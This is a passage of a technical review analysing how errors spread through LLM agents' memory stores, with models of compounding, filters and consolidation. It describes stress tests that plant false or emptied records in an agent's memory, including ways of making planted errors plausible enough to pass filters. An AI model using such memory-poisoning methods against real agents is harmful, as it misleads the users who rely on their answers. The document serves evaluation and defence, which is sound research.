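In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested a much higher dose of false records. They generated 1,000 true facts and 1,000 false variants from five short texts, including a recipe and a spacecraft's mission log. With all 2,000 stored, the agent's answers had an F1 score of 0.474. F1 measures overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and Li then added a filter in which a model rates five times how well the source text supports a fact, and the fact is stored if the average rating is at least 0.7. The false share fell from 50% to 1.2%, no true facts were lost, and F1 rose to 0.840. With a filter that admitted 60% of the facts at random, F1 was 0.443, so a smaller store does not explain the improvement.

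The unfiltered store held the true facts alongside the false ones, yet the score was low. If the agent picked between the two versions at random, and a false answer scored nothing, it would score half of 0.840, or 0.42. The actual score is only a little higher, so having the correct record in the store may offer little protection when nothing there indicates which version is right.

Zhang and Li's curves do not support their description of this harm as a cascade that compounds over a long run. When everything is stored, the false share stays at 50% for all 100 turns and the score levels off at about 0.45. The false share could hardly rise, because the experimenters supply the false facts at a fixed rate and the agent adds none of its own. The gap between the two runs widens because the false share in the filtered store falls, to below 3% by turn 90.

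For two other benchmarks, which use real conversations, Zhang and Li put the true version of every test fact into the store before presenting the false one. The filter cut the share of false facts from 50% to 34.1% on one benchmark and to 36.7% on the other, but the scores barely changed, from 0.227 to 0.230 and from 0.338 to 0.356. Zhang and Li explain that the filter's decisions have little effect on the answers because the true facts are already in the store. These benchmarks therefore measure how many false facts enter the store, but not how much damage they do.

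Freezing the store lets an experimenter measure the damage from wrong records separately from compounding. Xiong and colleagues did this by adding noise to their driving agent's starting records, and its success rate dropped rapidly within the first 500 tasks.

The curve could drop even if the agent wasn't getting worse. If it is cumulative, a few lucky successes early on can put it above the agent's actual success rate, and it then falls toward that rate as the agent attempts more tasks.

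### Counting descendants

A descendant is a wrong record that would not be in the store if the planted record had been correct. Suppose an experimenter plants 10 wrong records among 100, the store then grows to 500, and the agent deletes nothing. If the error does not spread, it will be in 2% of the final store. If the experimenter instead finds it in 6% of the store, or 30 records, then 10 are the planted records and 20 are descendants, an average of two per planted record.

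In this example, the affected share of the store fell from 10% to 6% while the number of affected records tripled, so a falling share doesn't show that an error has stopped spreading. The experimenter has to compare the final share with the 2% expected if the store had grown without the error spreading.

The count depends on recognizing descendants, which is easy if the planted error has a distinctive feature, such as an unusual wrong value. Jiang and colleagues mark every record that derives from a planted one, including records formed by later merges. Because a merge can restore the correct fact, they also ask the test question using only the marked records. By this test, 80% of the distortions and 65% of the omissions were still in memory at the end of the conversation. If a model rewrites its experience into general rules, a descendant may share no wording with the planted record, and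 tracing it takes other methods.

In a task stream, a descendant may also contain a different error from the planted record. A driving agent that reads a bad path for one left turn may produce a different bad path for the next, and it might have failed on that turn even without reading the first path. The experimenter therefore has to compare two whole runs, one with the planted records and one with correct records in their place. The number of descendants is the number of wrong records at the end of the first run, minus the number at the end of the second, minus the planted records that are still there.

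In the toy model, a store that starts with 100 correct records contains about 111 wrong ones by the time it reaches 500 records. If 10 of the first 100 are wrong, it contains about 133. The 22 additional wrong records are the 10 planted ones and 12 descendants, or 1.2 descendants per planted record.

That number depends on the length of the stream. By the time the store reaches 1,000 records, each planted record has about 2.2 descendants. To compare streams of different lengths, an experimenter can count how many wrong records each reading of a planted record adds directly. This rate is

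s(a − b),

where a − b is the damage per reading and s is the share of wrong results that the judge accepts. In the toy model, which stores everything, the rate is 0.5. With damage of 42 points, as in the coding cases, and a judge that accepts half of all wrong results, 100 readings would add about 21 wrong records.

### A stress test with emptied records

In *RoMeRL*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how errors spread in an agent that wrote to its own store. The agent worked through 500 operating-system tasks in ten rounds. In the first round, the researchers replaced 10% of the entries with versions that kept their titles, so the search could still find them, but left the field for the key action or reflection empty. They planted no more after that, and at the end of round ten they measured the share of such entries in the store.

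They compared three ways of managing the store. MemRL gives each entry a usefulness score Q and updates it after every task that retrieves the entry:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where r is the result of the task and α sets the size of the step. The agent prefers entries with high scores. The second method adds an upper confidence bound, or UCB, which is a bonus for entries that the agent has seldom used. RoMeRL, Yang and colleagues' own method, keeps at most four entries per task and replaces their contents as new attempts come in.

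| Method | Tasks solved in round 10 | Average score increases for emptied entries | Emptied share of the final store |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemRL | 79.2% | 3.7 | 1.02% |
| MemRL with UCB | 78.4% | 7.2 | 1.20% |
| RoMeRL | 82.0% | 2.4 | 0.15% |

The score increases come from a flaw in how credit is assigned. When the agent solves a task, every entry it retrieved for that task gets credit, even an entry with no content, which could hardly have helped.

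Yang and colleagues report that under MemRL, reading an emptied entry led to one additional entry with the same empty action. This is direct evidence of spread, but the amount seems to have been very small. Suppose each task adds one entry per round. The first round then produces 500 entries, 50 of them emptied, and the store reaches 5,000 by the end. Without spread, the emptied entries would make up 1.00% of the store. MemRL's 1.02% corresponds to 51 emptied entries, one more than were planted. UCB's 1.20% corresponds to 60, which is ten more than were planted, or 0.2 per planted entry.

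Yang and colleagues report that MemRL's store holds about 45,000 entries. This fits the assumption of one entry per task and round, since ten rounds of the household, operating-system and database tasks would produce 45,530. The single descendant also fits their report of one additional entry, if they mean one in the whole run. They can hardly mean one per retrieval, because the 50 planted entries had 3.7 score increases each and so must have been retrieved at least 185 times in total, and 185 descendants would have brought the emptied share to almost 5%.

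There could have been more descendants than this calculation gives, because the final share counts surviving planted entries and descendants together. If MemRL had discarded 20 planted entries, for example, 1.02% would mean 21 descendants. Labelling each planted entry would have made it possible to count the two groups separately.

The UCB result is consistent with the idea that spread depends on how often the agent reads a bad entry. The bonus led the agent to try more of its neglected entries, and the emptied entries received about twice as many score increases and produced more descendants. But the difference is only nine entries, which could easily be due to chance.

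RoMeRL removed nearly all the emptied entries, most of them within three rounds. Its store holds at most 2,000 entries for 500 tasks, so 0.15% of the store is at most three entries.

The emptied entries also did little damage. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, with no planted entries, MemRL solved 80.8% of the operating-system tasks in the last round and RoMeRL solved 82.4%. In the stress test, MemRL scored 1.6 points lower (eight tasks) and RoMeRL 0.4 points lower (two tasks), differences well within chance. But an empty entry is a mild error, because it contains no false instruction for the agent to copy and up to four other entries appear beside it in the prompt. A record containing a wrong command could do more damage and have many more descendants.

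### Choosing what to plant

Tests that plant obvious errors underestimate the damage, because the agent or a filter can reject them. Zhang and Li created some of their false facts by adding a clause that flatly contradicts the true one. They regard their filter's near-perfect result on the short texts as an upper bound, both because such contradictions are easy to detect and because the model that checked the facts belonged to the same family as the one that wrote them. In the real conversations, where each false fact differed from the true one in a single detail, about a third of the test facts that the filter accepted were false.

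To keep the planted errors plausible, Jiang and colleagues rejected any edit that added more than a few words, introduced a negation or mentioned that something was missing. They also rejected an edit if the record could no longer be used to answer other questions about the same turns, since a record that is damaged throughout can cause failures unrelated to the planted error. The errors that passed were hard to detect, and the assistant found no fault in two thirds of the distortion cases when it checked its own memory without being told that its answer was wrong.

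The choice of test tasks determines how often the agent reads the planted record. Jiang and colleagues asked about the facts they had changed, and the assistant retrieved the distorted records every time. This gives a good estimate of the damage per reading, but few tasks in a whole stream may need a given record. If only three tasks in a thousand retrieve a planted record, the overall success rate will barely change even if all three fail. An experimenter should therefore log every retrieval and report both the damage per reading and the effect on the stream's overall success rate.

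Correct information may also be available outside the store. In another test with wrong records, Peng and colleagues told the agent to inspect the workspace and refresh its information where needed. The agent did so in 105 of 150 cases but got only 42.0% of the cases right. By logging these checks, researchers can tell whether an agent never looked, looked in the wrong place, or looked and still followed the wrong record.

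The dose, meaning the number of wrong records planted, matters because wrong records can reinforce one another. Peng and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both planted one error at a time, which is the simplest way to estimate the damage per reading. But an agent that ignores one odd record out of five might follow three that agree. To test this, an experimenter could run the same stream with 0, 5, 10 and 20 planted records among the first 100. In the toy model, each planted record has 1.2 descendants by the time the store reaches 500, whatever the dose. If the number of descendants per planted record rises with the dose in a real agent, the wrong records are probably reinforcing one another.

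Even a plausible planted error may be easier or harder to spot than the agent's own mistakes. Jiang and colleagues planted errors only where the assistant had answered correctly, so it could handle the material. An agent's own errors tend to occur on tasks it finds difficult, where it is less likely to recognize a bad record. But the record of a real failure may contain error messages and abandoned steps that help the agent recognize it as bad, while a planted record can look correct apart from one false detail.

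An experimenter can get around this by collecting wrong records from the agent's earlier runs and planting them in place of correct records of the same tasks. The errors are then ones the agent really makes, and the experimenter still controls which version the agent reads.

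## When the share of wrong records grows, settles or shrinks

The wrong share of a memory store rises when new records are wrong more often than the records already there, and falls when they are wrong less often. Let w be the wrong share, n the number of records, and g(w) the chance that the next stored record is wrong. In a store that never deletes anything,

n · dw/dn = g(w) − w.

The share of wrong records stops changing when g(w) = w. In the toy model of compounding, the agent stores every result, so g(w) is the error rate, 0.2 + 0.5w, and the share settles at 40%. A useful filter lowers g(w) by rejecting a larger fraction of the wrong results than of the right ones.

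### The toy model with a filter

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right results and 50% of wrong ones. With an error rate of e = 0.2 + 0.5w, the wrong share among new records is

g(w) = 0.5e / (0.5e + 0.9(1 − e)).

Setting this equal to w gives

0.2w² − 0.57w + 0.1 = 0.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is w ≈ 0.188, so the share of wrong records settles near 19% instead of 40%. The error rate settles at 29.4%, just under the memory-off rate of 30%. The table shows what happens if the judge still accepts 90% of right results but accepts fewer or more of the wrong ones.

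| Wrong results accepted | Wrong share settles at | Error rate settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 70% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 29.4% |
| 30% | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 21.5% |

The long-run level depends only on the ratio of the two acceptance rates. A judge that accepts 45% of right results and 25% of wrong ones leads to the same 18.8%, but the store takes longer to reach it. Memory beats no memory in the long run only if the judge accepts wrong results at less than 58% of the rate at which it accepts right ones. For the judges that Hajimiri and colleagues tested on simulated websites, this ratio ranged from about 28% to 87%.

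The same filter can make the share of wrong records rise or fall, depending on the starting share. If 30% of the records are wrong, the agent errs on 35% of tasks, but only 23% of the records that pass the judge are wrong. The share therefore falls towards 19%. The number of wrong records still grows, because the store deletes nothing.

### Stores that overwrite their entries

Many memory systems, RoMeRL among them, replace old records instead of keeping them all. Yang and colleagues model such a store as a fixed set of slots, each of which is either clean or erroneous. At each update, a clean slot becomes erroneous with probability c, and an erroneous slot becomes clean with probability d. If p is the chance that a slot is erroneous now, the chance after the next update is

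(1 − d)p + c(1 − p).

The first term covers erroneous slots that stay erroneous, and the second covers clean slots that go bad. Setting the sum equal to p gives the steady state:

p = c / (c + d).

If 2% of clean slots become erroneous at each update and 8% of erroneous ones recover, the share of erroneous slots settles at 20%, and an error lasts 12.5 updates on average. Yang and colleagues state the result as an upper bound because they assume only a maximum for c, the rate at which clean slots become erroneous, and a minimum for d, the rate at which erroneous slots recover.

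An erroneous entry, in their sense, is one that does not help the agent, although the tasks that retrieve it succeed more often than they would without it. Such an entry need not be false.

There is no measurement to compare with the prediction. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, write that Yang and colleagues measured the steady state on ALFWorld and LifelongAgentBench, but the results on those benchmarks are mainly success rates. Yang and colleagues never estimated c or d because, they explain, they would have to run tasks with and without each entry to find out which entries help. The nearest evidence is their stress test with emptied entries, in which RoMeRL replaced most of those entries within three rounds. This implies a recovery rate of at least 21% per round for that kind of fault, but the test gives no value for c, so it cannot check the formula.

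The formula also leaves out compounding, because it holds c constant no matter how many slots contain errors. In an agent that copies its records, c would rise with p.

Overwriting mainly changes how fast the share of wrong records can move. In a growing store, the 10,000th record can move it by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. In a store with 500 slots, each overwritten entry can move it by a fifth of a percentage point, however long the agent has been running, so errors and corrections both keep spreading without slowing down.

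### One question asked 150 times

Chen and colleagues, who are not the team behind EvoLink-Bench, studied a store that only grows. Their agent repeatedly answers the same question, for example about a figure for an invented company, which the model can't have learned in training. The store starts with ten records, and in the main experiment nine of them give a number with one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent retrieves eight records at random, answers the question and adds its answer to the store. No judge checks the answers, and the prompt contains no warning that records may be wrong.

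Chen and colleagues' central measurement is the copy function γ(φ), the probability that the agent gives a false answer when a fraction φ of the retrieved records is false. At each step, they log how many of the eight retrieved records are false and whether the answer is true. They then calculate the share of false answers for each number of false records from 0 to 8, without fitting a curve. The table shows the results for five models over 44 invented topics, along with how often more than half of the records in the store ended up false. All figures are percentages.

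| Model | 1 of 8 false | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Stores more than half false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 93 | 100 | 68 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1 | 13 | 27 | 59 | 86 | 100 | 70 |
| Phi-4 | 5 | 6 | 21 | 52 | 91 | 100 | 73 |
| Ministral 8B | 3 | 4 | 21 | 71 | 86 | 100 | 82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 31 | 54 | 88 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

Qwen's first two figures rest on only 2 and 16 answers, since its stores rarely contained so few false records.

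Averaging γ over the possible retrievals gives the chance of a false answer when a fraction f of the whole store is false. If that chance is below f, the false share should fall, and Chen and colleagues call the store self-cleaning. By this measure, a store that was 90% false was self-cleaning with four of the five models. With Gemma, for example, the chance of a false answer is about 80%.

Chen and colleagues count a run as captured if more than half of its final records are false, and 173 of 220 runs were captured. The final false share was at most 31% in 39 runs and between 31% and 51% in only eight. Two runs with Gemma ended far apart, although in both the agent first retrieved seven false records and one true one. In one run it gave the true answer, then gave it 147 more times, and the store ended 7% false. In the other it gave the false answer and never gave the true one, so the store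 ended 99.4% false. That is the highest possible share, because the one true record from the start is still among the final 160.

The average final share of wrong records over all 220 runs was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of it. The average therefore poorly describes what happens to any one store.

### Did the stores really clean themselves?

The self-cleaning label depends on an approximation that is poor for a small store. The formula treats the eight retrieved records as independent draws. The agent actually draws eight different records out of ten, of which only one is true, so it must retrieve either seven false records (with probability 0.8) or eight (0.2). With the figures in the table, the chance that Gemma's first answer is false is

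0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 94%.

The chance is 93% for Phi-4 and 92% for Qwen. All three are above 90%, so these stores tend to get worse from the first step. For Granite and Ministral it is 89%, so their stores are hardly cleaned. These numbers make capture less surprising than the paper's title suggests.

The copy function is harder to reconcile with the runs in which Gemma's store began with only one false record out of ten, because capture still occurred in 10 of those 20 runs. According to the table, Gemma almost never repeats a false record unless at least seven of the eight are false. An agent that followed the copy function would therefore almost never get from one false record to a mostly false store.

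The likely explanation is that topics differ and the curve averages over them. With some pairs of numbers, Gemma may tend to choose the false one even when most records give the true one. The few low-contamination readings in the main experiment come mostly from runs that escaped, and so from topics where the model tended to choose the true number. Chen and colleagues also tested nine topics in a variant where the first 45 answers were true by design. The stores of all five models ended about two thirds false on four topics and less than a quarter false on the other five. The topic accounted for 69% of the variation in that experiment and the model for 14%.

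Differences between topics might also explain two results that Chen and colleagues leave unexplained. First, whether the false share had risen or fallen after two steps predicted the outcome in 12 of the first 15 runs. Second, when they increased the starting store from 10 to 80 records, the spread of outcomes for each model hardly narrowed, although chance should matter much less in a larger store. If a model favours one version of a number from the start, the outcome is largely settled early and a larger store makes little difference. Estimating a separate copy function for each topic would test this.

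Chen and colleagues checked the copy function by simulating an agent that follows only that function. When they measured the function on three topics, the simulation predicted capture in 8.5% of Gemma's runs, but the actual rate was 68%. When they used all 44 topics, it predicted 61%. When they measured the function on half of the topics and predicted the other half, the average error was 7 to 8 percentage points. The copy function therefore predicts capture rates fairly well for new topics with the same starting mix. Gemma's results with one false record in ten suggest that the prediction does not hold for a different mix.

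Capture also occurred with larger models. When nine in ten records were false at the start, all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 20 with GPT-4o ended in capture. Chen and colleagues had expected fewer than half of the runs with these two commercial models to end that way.

### Facts the model already knows

Invented facts are close to a worst case, because the model can rely only on the store. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 real capital cities, using another real capital as the false answer. When all eight retrieved records were false, the agent repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts it knew least well and 41% for those it knew best, compared with 100% for invented facts. When one record in ten was false at the start, capture occurred in only about 19 of 360 runs.

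This difference affects where the share of wrong records can settle. With invented facts, a store of only true records produces only true answers, and a store of only false records produces only false ones, so either store stays as it is. If an agent gives a false answer 41% of the time when everything it reads is false, a completely false store cannot last, because 59% of new records will be true. This follows from the equation for the wrong share, but the 41% is an average. It could combine some facts on which the agent always answers correctly despite the false records with others on which it always repeats them.

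Chen and colleagues also derive a condition for a rare error to spread. If a small fraction f of the store is false and the agent retrieves k records, the chance of retrieving one false record is about kf. The chance of a false answer is then about kf · γ(1/k). The false share grows if this exceeds f, which means

γ(1/k) > 1/k.

When the agent retrieves eight records, an error spreads if the agent copies a single false record among them more than one time in eight. This threshold applies when the agent makes no errors of its own. In the toy model, the agent always makes some, so the share of wrong records can never fall to zero.

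In the runs with real capitals, this rule correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copying rate came from the same runs whose outcomes the rule predicted. The false share also fell in most runs, so always predicting a fall would have had a high success rate too.

### What a falling score measures

When a store that keeps every record fills with false ones, the agent's score can fall even though no true record is lost. Chen and colleagues conclude that in this case the agent answers less consistently but has not lost information. They express the score as C × s, where C is the share of questions the agent can answer at all and s reflects how consistently it settles on one answer.

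To test this, they built memory stores in which a fixed share of the records was false, and had the agent answer each question eight times, with a new random retrieval each time. When 90% of the records were false, four models were right on 12.5% to 23.4% of single attempts, but at least one of the eight attempts was right for 62.5% to 75% of the questions. For Gemma, the two figures were 18.8% and 62.5%, which makes s about 0.3.

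The result is useful for diagnosis because, if the right answer turns up in some attempts, the developer may only need to find and remove the false records, not collect the facts again. But the agent is still much less useful in practice, whatever its store contains. Someone who asks it once gets a wrong answer about four times out of five, and eight attempts help only if there is a way to recognize the right answer. For a quarter or more of the questions, none of the eight attempts was right.

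The claim also applies only to stores that delete nothing. If a system overwrites or prunes its records, it may lose the last correct one, and a falling score can then reflect a real loss of information.

### Copying that depends on the majority

The toy model settles at a single share of wrong records because each task uses one record and a wrong record always has the same effect. The chance of an error therefore rises linearly with that share. The copy functions Chen and colleagues measured are much steeper in places. Gemma gave a false answer 10% of the time with six false records and 93% of the time with seven.

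A variant of the toy model shows what a steep rise can do. The agent stores everything, as before, but retrieves three records at random. It errs 10% of the time if at least two are right and 90% of the time if at least two are wrong. The chance that at least two are wrong is 3w² − 2w³, so the share stops moving where

w = 0.1 + 0.8(3w² − 2w³).

This has three solutions, with about 15%, 50% and 85% of records wrong. The middle one is a tipping point. A store that is less than half wrong drifts towards 15%, and one that is more than half wrong drifts towards 85%. The same agent with the same rules can therefore end up with a mostly right or a mostly wrong memory, depending on how it starts and on luck in the first few tasks.

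In a related check, Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a program that gave a false answer 30% of the time, whatever the store contained. Of 300 runs, 113 ended in the middle range, where runs with the real model almost never ended. The split into two outcomes therefore depends on the model copying false records more often as their number rises.

### Retrieval by similarity

Chen and colleagues compared retrieving records at random with retrieving them by similarity, as ranked by MiniLM, a small text encoder. Switching from random to similarity retrieval cut capture from 53% of runs to 3% when one record in ten was false at the start, but raised it from 93% to 100% when nine in ten were false. Each rate comes from at most 30 runs, but the drop from 53% to 3% is too large to attribute to chance.

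The ranking made outcomes more extreme because it returned the same records every time. In a preliminary test, the agent got the same eight records at both steps in all 59 pairs of consecutive steps, so the mix of true and false records it saw did not vary by chance. The encoder could not favour the true records either, because it compares records with the question, and the false digit is in the answer.

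### Clusters of similar tasks

In a store that covers many kinds of task, similarity retrieval also divides the records into clusters of similar tasks that hardly affect one another. A question about heating food retrieves records about heating food, so correct records about cleaning are no help if the heating records are wrong. If 100 starting records cover 20 clusters equally, each cluster has only five, and a few early mistakes can be enough to make its share of wrong records keep growing.

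Suppose each of the 20 clusters follows the three-record model, and the error rate settles at 14.6% in 18 of them and at 85.4% in the other two. If all clusters are equally common, the overall error rate is 21.7%, below the memory-off rate of 30%. The agent appears to benefit from its memory overall, but it still fails on most tasks in two clusters, and more experience won't lower the error rate there.

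Chen and colleagues gave each topic its own store and showed that some topics can end up mostly false while others end up mostly true. The same may happen to clusters within a single store, but that is an inference, and nobody has measured it in the work discussed here. Real clusters also overlap, so a correct record from a neighbouring cluster could help a bad one recover, while a wrong record could spread the error further. Testing this would mean labelling the tasks by kind and reporting the error rate and the share of wrong records for each kind.

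The toy model also assumes that good and bad luck even out over a long stream. In a small cluster, a few hard tasks at the start can determine whether the share of wrong records grows, settles or shrinks, and the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues describe would strengthen the effect of those early tasks.

### Bringing the wrong share down

Adding verified records lowers the wrong share, and early records lower it far more than late ones. One true record cuts the wrong share by about 9% of its value in a ten-record store, but by only 0.7% in a 150-record store. Chen and colleagues tested this by making 15 of the 150 answers true by design. Capture occurred in 20% of runs when those answers came first, 33% when they were spread evenly, and 40% when they came last, compared with 47% without them. Each figure comes from only 15 runs. A larger test, with 45 true answers and 220 runs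 per schedule, produced the same order. The final false share averaged 59% of its possible maximum with early answers, 67% with evenly spread ones, and 77% with late ones.

A filter can also raise the share of wrong records if its decisions depend on what is already in the store. Chen and colleagues tried one that accepted an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the retrieved records. With all five models, it helped or did no harm in stores that began 10% false and made things worse in stores that began 90% false. In a repeat with three models, the average final false share was between 73% and 93% without the filter and 99.4% with it. Once most of the store is wrong, this filter rejects corrections and accepts nearly all wrong results, whereas the toy filter always accepts 50% of them. A developer who wants the wrong share to fall therefore needs a filter that uses evidence from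 outside the memory, such as a simulator's state or a test that the answer must pass.

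## What happens when a model keeps rewriting its own lessons

A model can introduce errors as it writes its lessons, so its memory can contain errors even when every attempt it learned from was correct. Repeated rewriting makes this worse. If each rewrite kept 99% of the useful details, only 15% would remain after 190 rewrites.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured what consolidation does to good experience. In their main experiments, the model wrote its lessons from successful attempts or from solutions known to be correct. They compared a one-pass run, in which the model reads the whole pool of trajectories and writes its lessons in a single update, with a streamed run, in which it reads the same pool in batches and updates its lessons after each batch. Because the material is the same, any difference beyond chance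 comes from how the model consolidated it. When the stream consists of correct solutions, the agent's own attempts never enter its memory, so no error can return through them.

### Puzzles with known solutions

Much of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI Stream, a test that Zhang and colleagues built from small puzzles on grids of coloured cells. The agent sees ten pairs of input and output grids and writes a Python function that turns each input into its output. A generator makes each puzzle by combining one of six families with one of seven skills. The family determines which objects change, such as the largest one or those inside a frame, and the skill determines what happens to them, such as recolouring or mirroring. The experimenters therefore know which puzzles belong together and can check whether a lesson mixes up two families.

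The agent's store has two parts, a buffer of solved puzzles and a list of lessons. At each step, the agent can retain a solved puzzle, delete an entry, or consolidate puzzles from the buffer into lessons. In the forced mode, it must consolidate every time and cannot carry solved puzzles over to the next step. In the automatic mode, it chooses whether to consolidate. In a third mode, it can only retain or delete.

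To consolidate its lessons, the model reads the current list and some solved puzzles, then returns a complete replacement list. It can keep a lesson by giving its number, merge several lessons, or write a new one. Any lesson it doesn't mention disappears. In one logged step, the list held a single lesson about puzzles whose output places two grids side by side. The model read two newly solved puzzles about frames, wrote a lesson from each, and left out the old lesson, although nothing in the new puzzles contradicted it.

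### Nineteen problems the model had solved

In the best-known result, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles it had solved without memory, one at a time and with the correct solution to each, and updated its lessons after every puzzle. After ten passes, it solved only 10 of the 19, or 52.6%. When it consolidated all 19 in a single update, it solved 18. The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' paper gives 54% as the failure rate, but elsewhere the paper gives 54% as the success rate and 46% as the failure rate, which roughly matches 10 out of 19.

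The starting score of 100% is misleading because Zhang and colleagues chose puzzles that the model had already solved. A model that solves a puzzle half the time may happen to solve it during selection, but it will still fail that puzzle in half of the later runs, with or without memory.

The spread between runs gives a rough idea of how far the score would fall without memory. In ten runs on 50 test puzzles, GPT-5.4 without memory solved 19.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If p is the chance of solving a given puzzle and the outcomes are independent, the variance is Σp(1 − p), or about 3.2. The expected number of puzzles that the model solves in one run and again in the next is

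Σp² = Σp − Σp(1 − p) = 19.3 − 3.2 = 16.1,

which is 83% of 19.3. So if the 19 puzzles are the ones the model solved in a single run, which their number suggests, it would solve about 83% of them again without memory. Ten runs give only a loose estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Some of the fall from 100% to 52.6% is therefore an effect of the selection.

Comparing one-pass and streamed consolidation avoids this problem because the selection affects both equally. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, the one-pass lessons averaged 70.0% and the streamed lessons 55.8%. This 14-point gap is a third of the original 42 points, but at about four standard errors, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

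### The reply with 33 problems

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test on a larger set, which they describe as every puzzle that GPT-5.4 solved without memory in at least five of ten runs.

| Condition | Average success rate | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

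The runs that selected these puzzles apparently also supplied the baseline. A success rate of 58.5% on 33 puzzles is 19.3 puzzles solved per run, the same as the no-memory average on the full set of 50. The standard deviations also match, at 1.8 puzzles. The baseline therefore includes the lucky successes that got some of the puzzles selected.

The size of this inflation depends on the selection rule. If a puzzle needed five successes in ten runs to be selected, a selected puzzle with a true success rate of 50% would average 60% in those runs. But the matching totals also imply that the model never solved any of the other 17 puzzles, so perhaps one success in ten was enough. In that case, a selected puzzle with a true rate of 20% would average about 22%. Selection alone could therefore explain the drop of 3.4 points after the first pass.

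The study's best evidence that repeated updates did harm is the further drop of 16.6 points between the first pass and the tenth. Both scores come after the selection, so the selection could not have caused this drop. The drop is also about seven standard errors if the ten runs are independent.

After one pass, the model never solved 11 of the 33 puzzles, but it solved the other 22 in 83% of the runs. The last column shows this loss, which is not visible in the average. The lessons apparently made some puzzles easier and others impossible. Selection guarantees the 33 out of 33 in the first row, but it is unlikely to explain the loss of 11, because even a model with only a 30% chance of solving a puzzle would fail ten times in a row less than 3% of the time. This consistency could mean that all ten runs used the same lessons. If so, the small spread between runs shows how reliably the agent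 solves puzzles with those lessons, and a second set might produce better or worse results.

### Puzzles that never entered the store

Zhang and colleagues also streamed 400 puzzles with their correct solutions through the store and tested GPT-5.4 on 50 held-out puzzles from the same families. The table gives average success rates over ten runs. Without memory, the rate was 38.6%.

| Puzzles per update | Consolidation | After 100 puzzles | After 200 | After 400 |
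|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forced | 51.8 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| 1 | Automatic | 51.4 | 40.4 | 49.0 |
| 8 | Forced | 38.4 | 52.6 | 47.8 |
| 8 | Automatic | 35.6 | 46.0 | 39.8 |
| 32 | Forced | 56.2 | 50.4 | 59.0 |
| 32 | Automatic | 58.6 | 56.2 | 55.4 |

All six versions ended above the no-memory rate, one by barely a point, so the lessons still helped overall on unseen puzzles. Three scored higher after 400 puzzles than after 100, which means continued consolidation doesn't always cause a decline. According to the abstract, agents free to choose were twice as accurate as those forced to consolidate, but no such gap appears here. The automatic mode finished ahead only with one puzzle per update.

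Larger batches gave better results. A model that gets 32 puzzles at once has more evidence about which ones belong together, and it also updates its lessons less often. But even the best version solved far fewer puzzles than an agent that kept the correct solutions and wrote no lessons, which solved 76.6%.

### Which part of an update does the damage

To find out what causes this gap, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could see or do at each update. The table gives success rates on the same held-out puzzles after 400 forced updates, each on one puzzle.

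| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Default: the model can add, edit, merge and delete lessons | 43.2 |
| Add only, with earlier lessons visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete, without editing | 64.0 |
| Add only, with earlier lessons hidden | 70.0 |
| Raw trajectories, no lessons | 76.6 |

The two add-only versions differ only in whether the model sees its earlier lessons while it writes the next one. Hiding them raised the success rate by 20 points. This is the study's most direct measure of errors passing from one update to the next, because a flawed lesson cannot affect a new one if the model does not see it.

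Part of the gain may have come from the agent having more lessons to draw on, as well as cleaner ones. A model that sees an existing lesson may decide that a new puzzle doesn't need its own. With eight puzzles per update, hiding the earlier lessons left the store with almost five times as many entries, and something similar may have happened with one puzzle per update.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that editing lessons in place is the most damaging part of the process and that forbidding it recovers most of the gap to raw trajectories. The add-only version doesn't support the second claim, because it recovers only 6.8 of the 33.4 points, but it is a poor test of editing because it also forbids deletion. The add-and-delete version is a better test, and it recovers 20.8 points, or 62% of the gap. Hiding earlier lessons recovers about as much (20 points), so in this setting neither editing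 lessons nor keeping earlier ones visible is clearly more damaging.

Results in the other settings support their first claim. The table below shows the change in percentage points from each restriction. The effect of forbidding edits is the add-and-delete version's result minus the default's after 400 puzzles. For updates of eight puzzles, the effect of hiding lessons is the difference after 200 puzzles, because the store with hidden lessons outgrew the model's context window before the end.

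| Puzzles per update | Consolidation | Forbidding edits | Hiding earlier lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forced | +20.8 | +20.0 |
| 1 | Automatic | +11.0 | +10.0 |
| 8 | Forced | +18.2 | −2.0 |
| 8 | Automatic | +24.2 | −14.0 |

Forbidding edits helped in all four settings, whereas hiding earlier lessons helped only when the model updated after every puzzle. Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeing earlier lessons passes on mistakes but also shows the model where new material belongs. Mistakes have 400 chances to be passed on when the model updates after every puzzle, compared with 50 when it updates after every eight. This explanation is plausible, but the restricted versions appear to be single runs, and in the repeated experiments one run typically differed from the average by about four points. A two-point effect could therefore easily be chance variation, though effects of 20 points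 are hard to dismiss.

Even the best restricted version scored 6.6 points below raw trajectories. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to information that the model loses the first time it summarizes a puzzle. But the raw trajectories contained working Python code, while the lessons were prose. When the researchers stored the trajectories as prose instead, the agent solved 70.4%, almost the same as with the hidden lessons. The first summary may therefore lose mostly the code.

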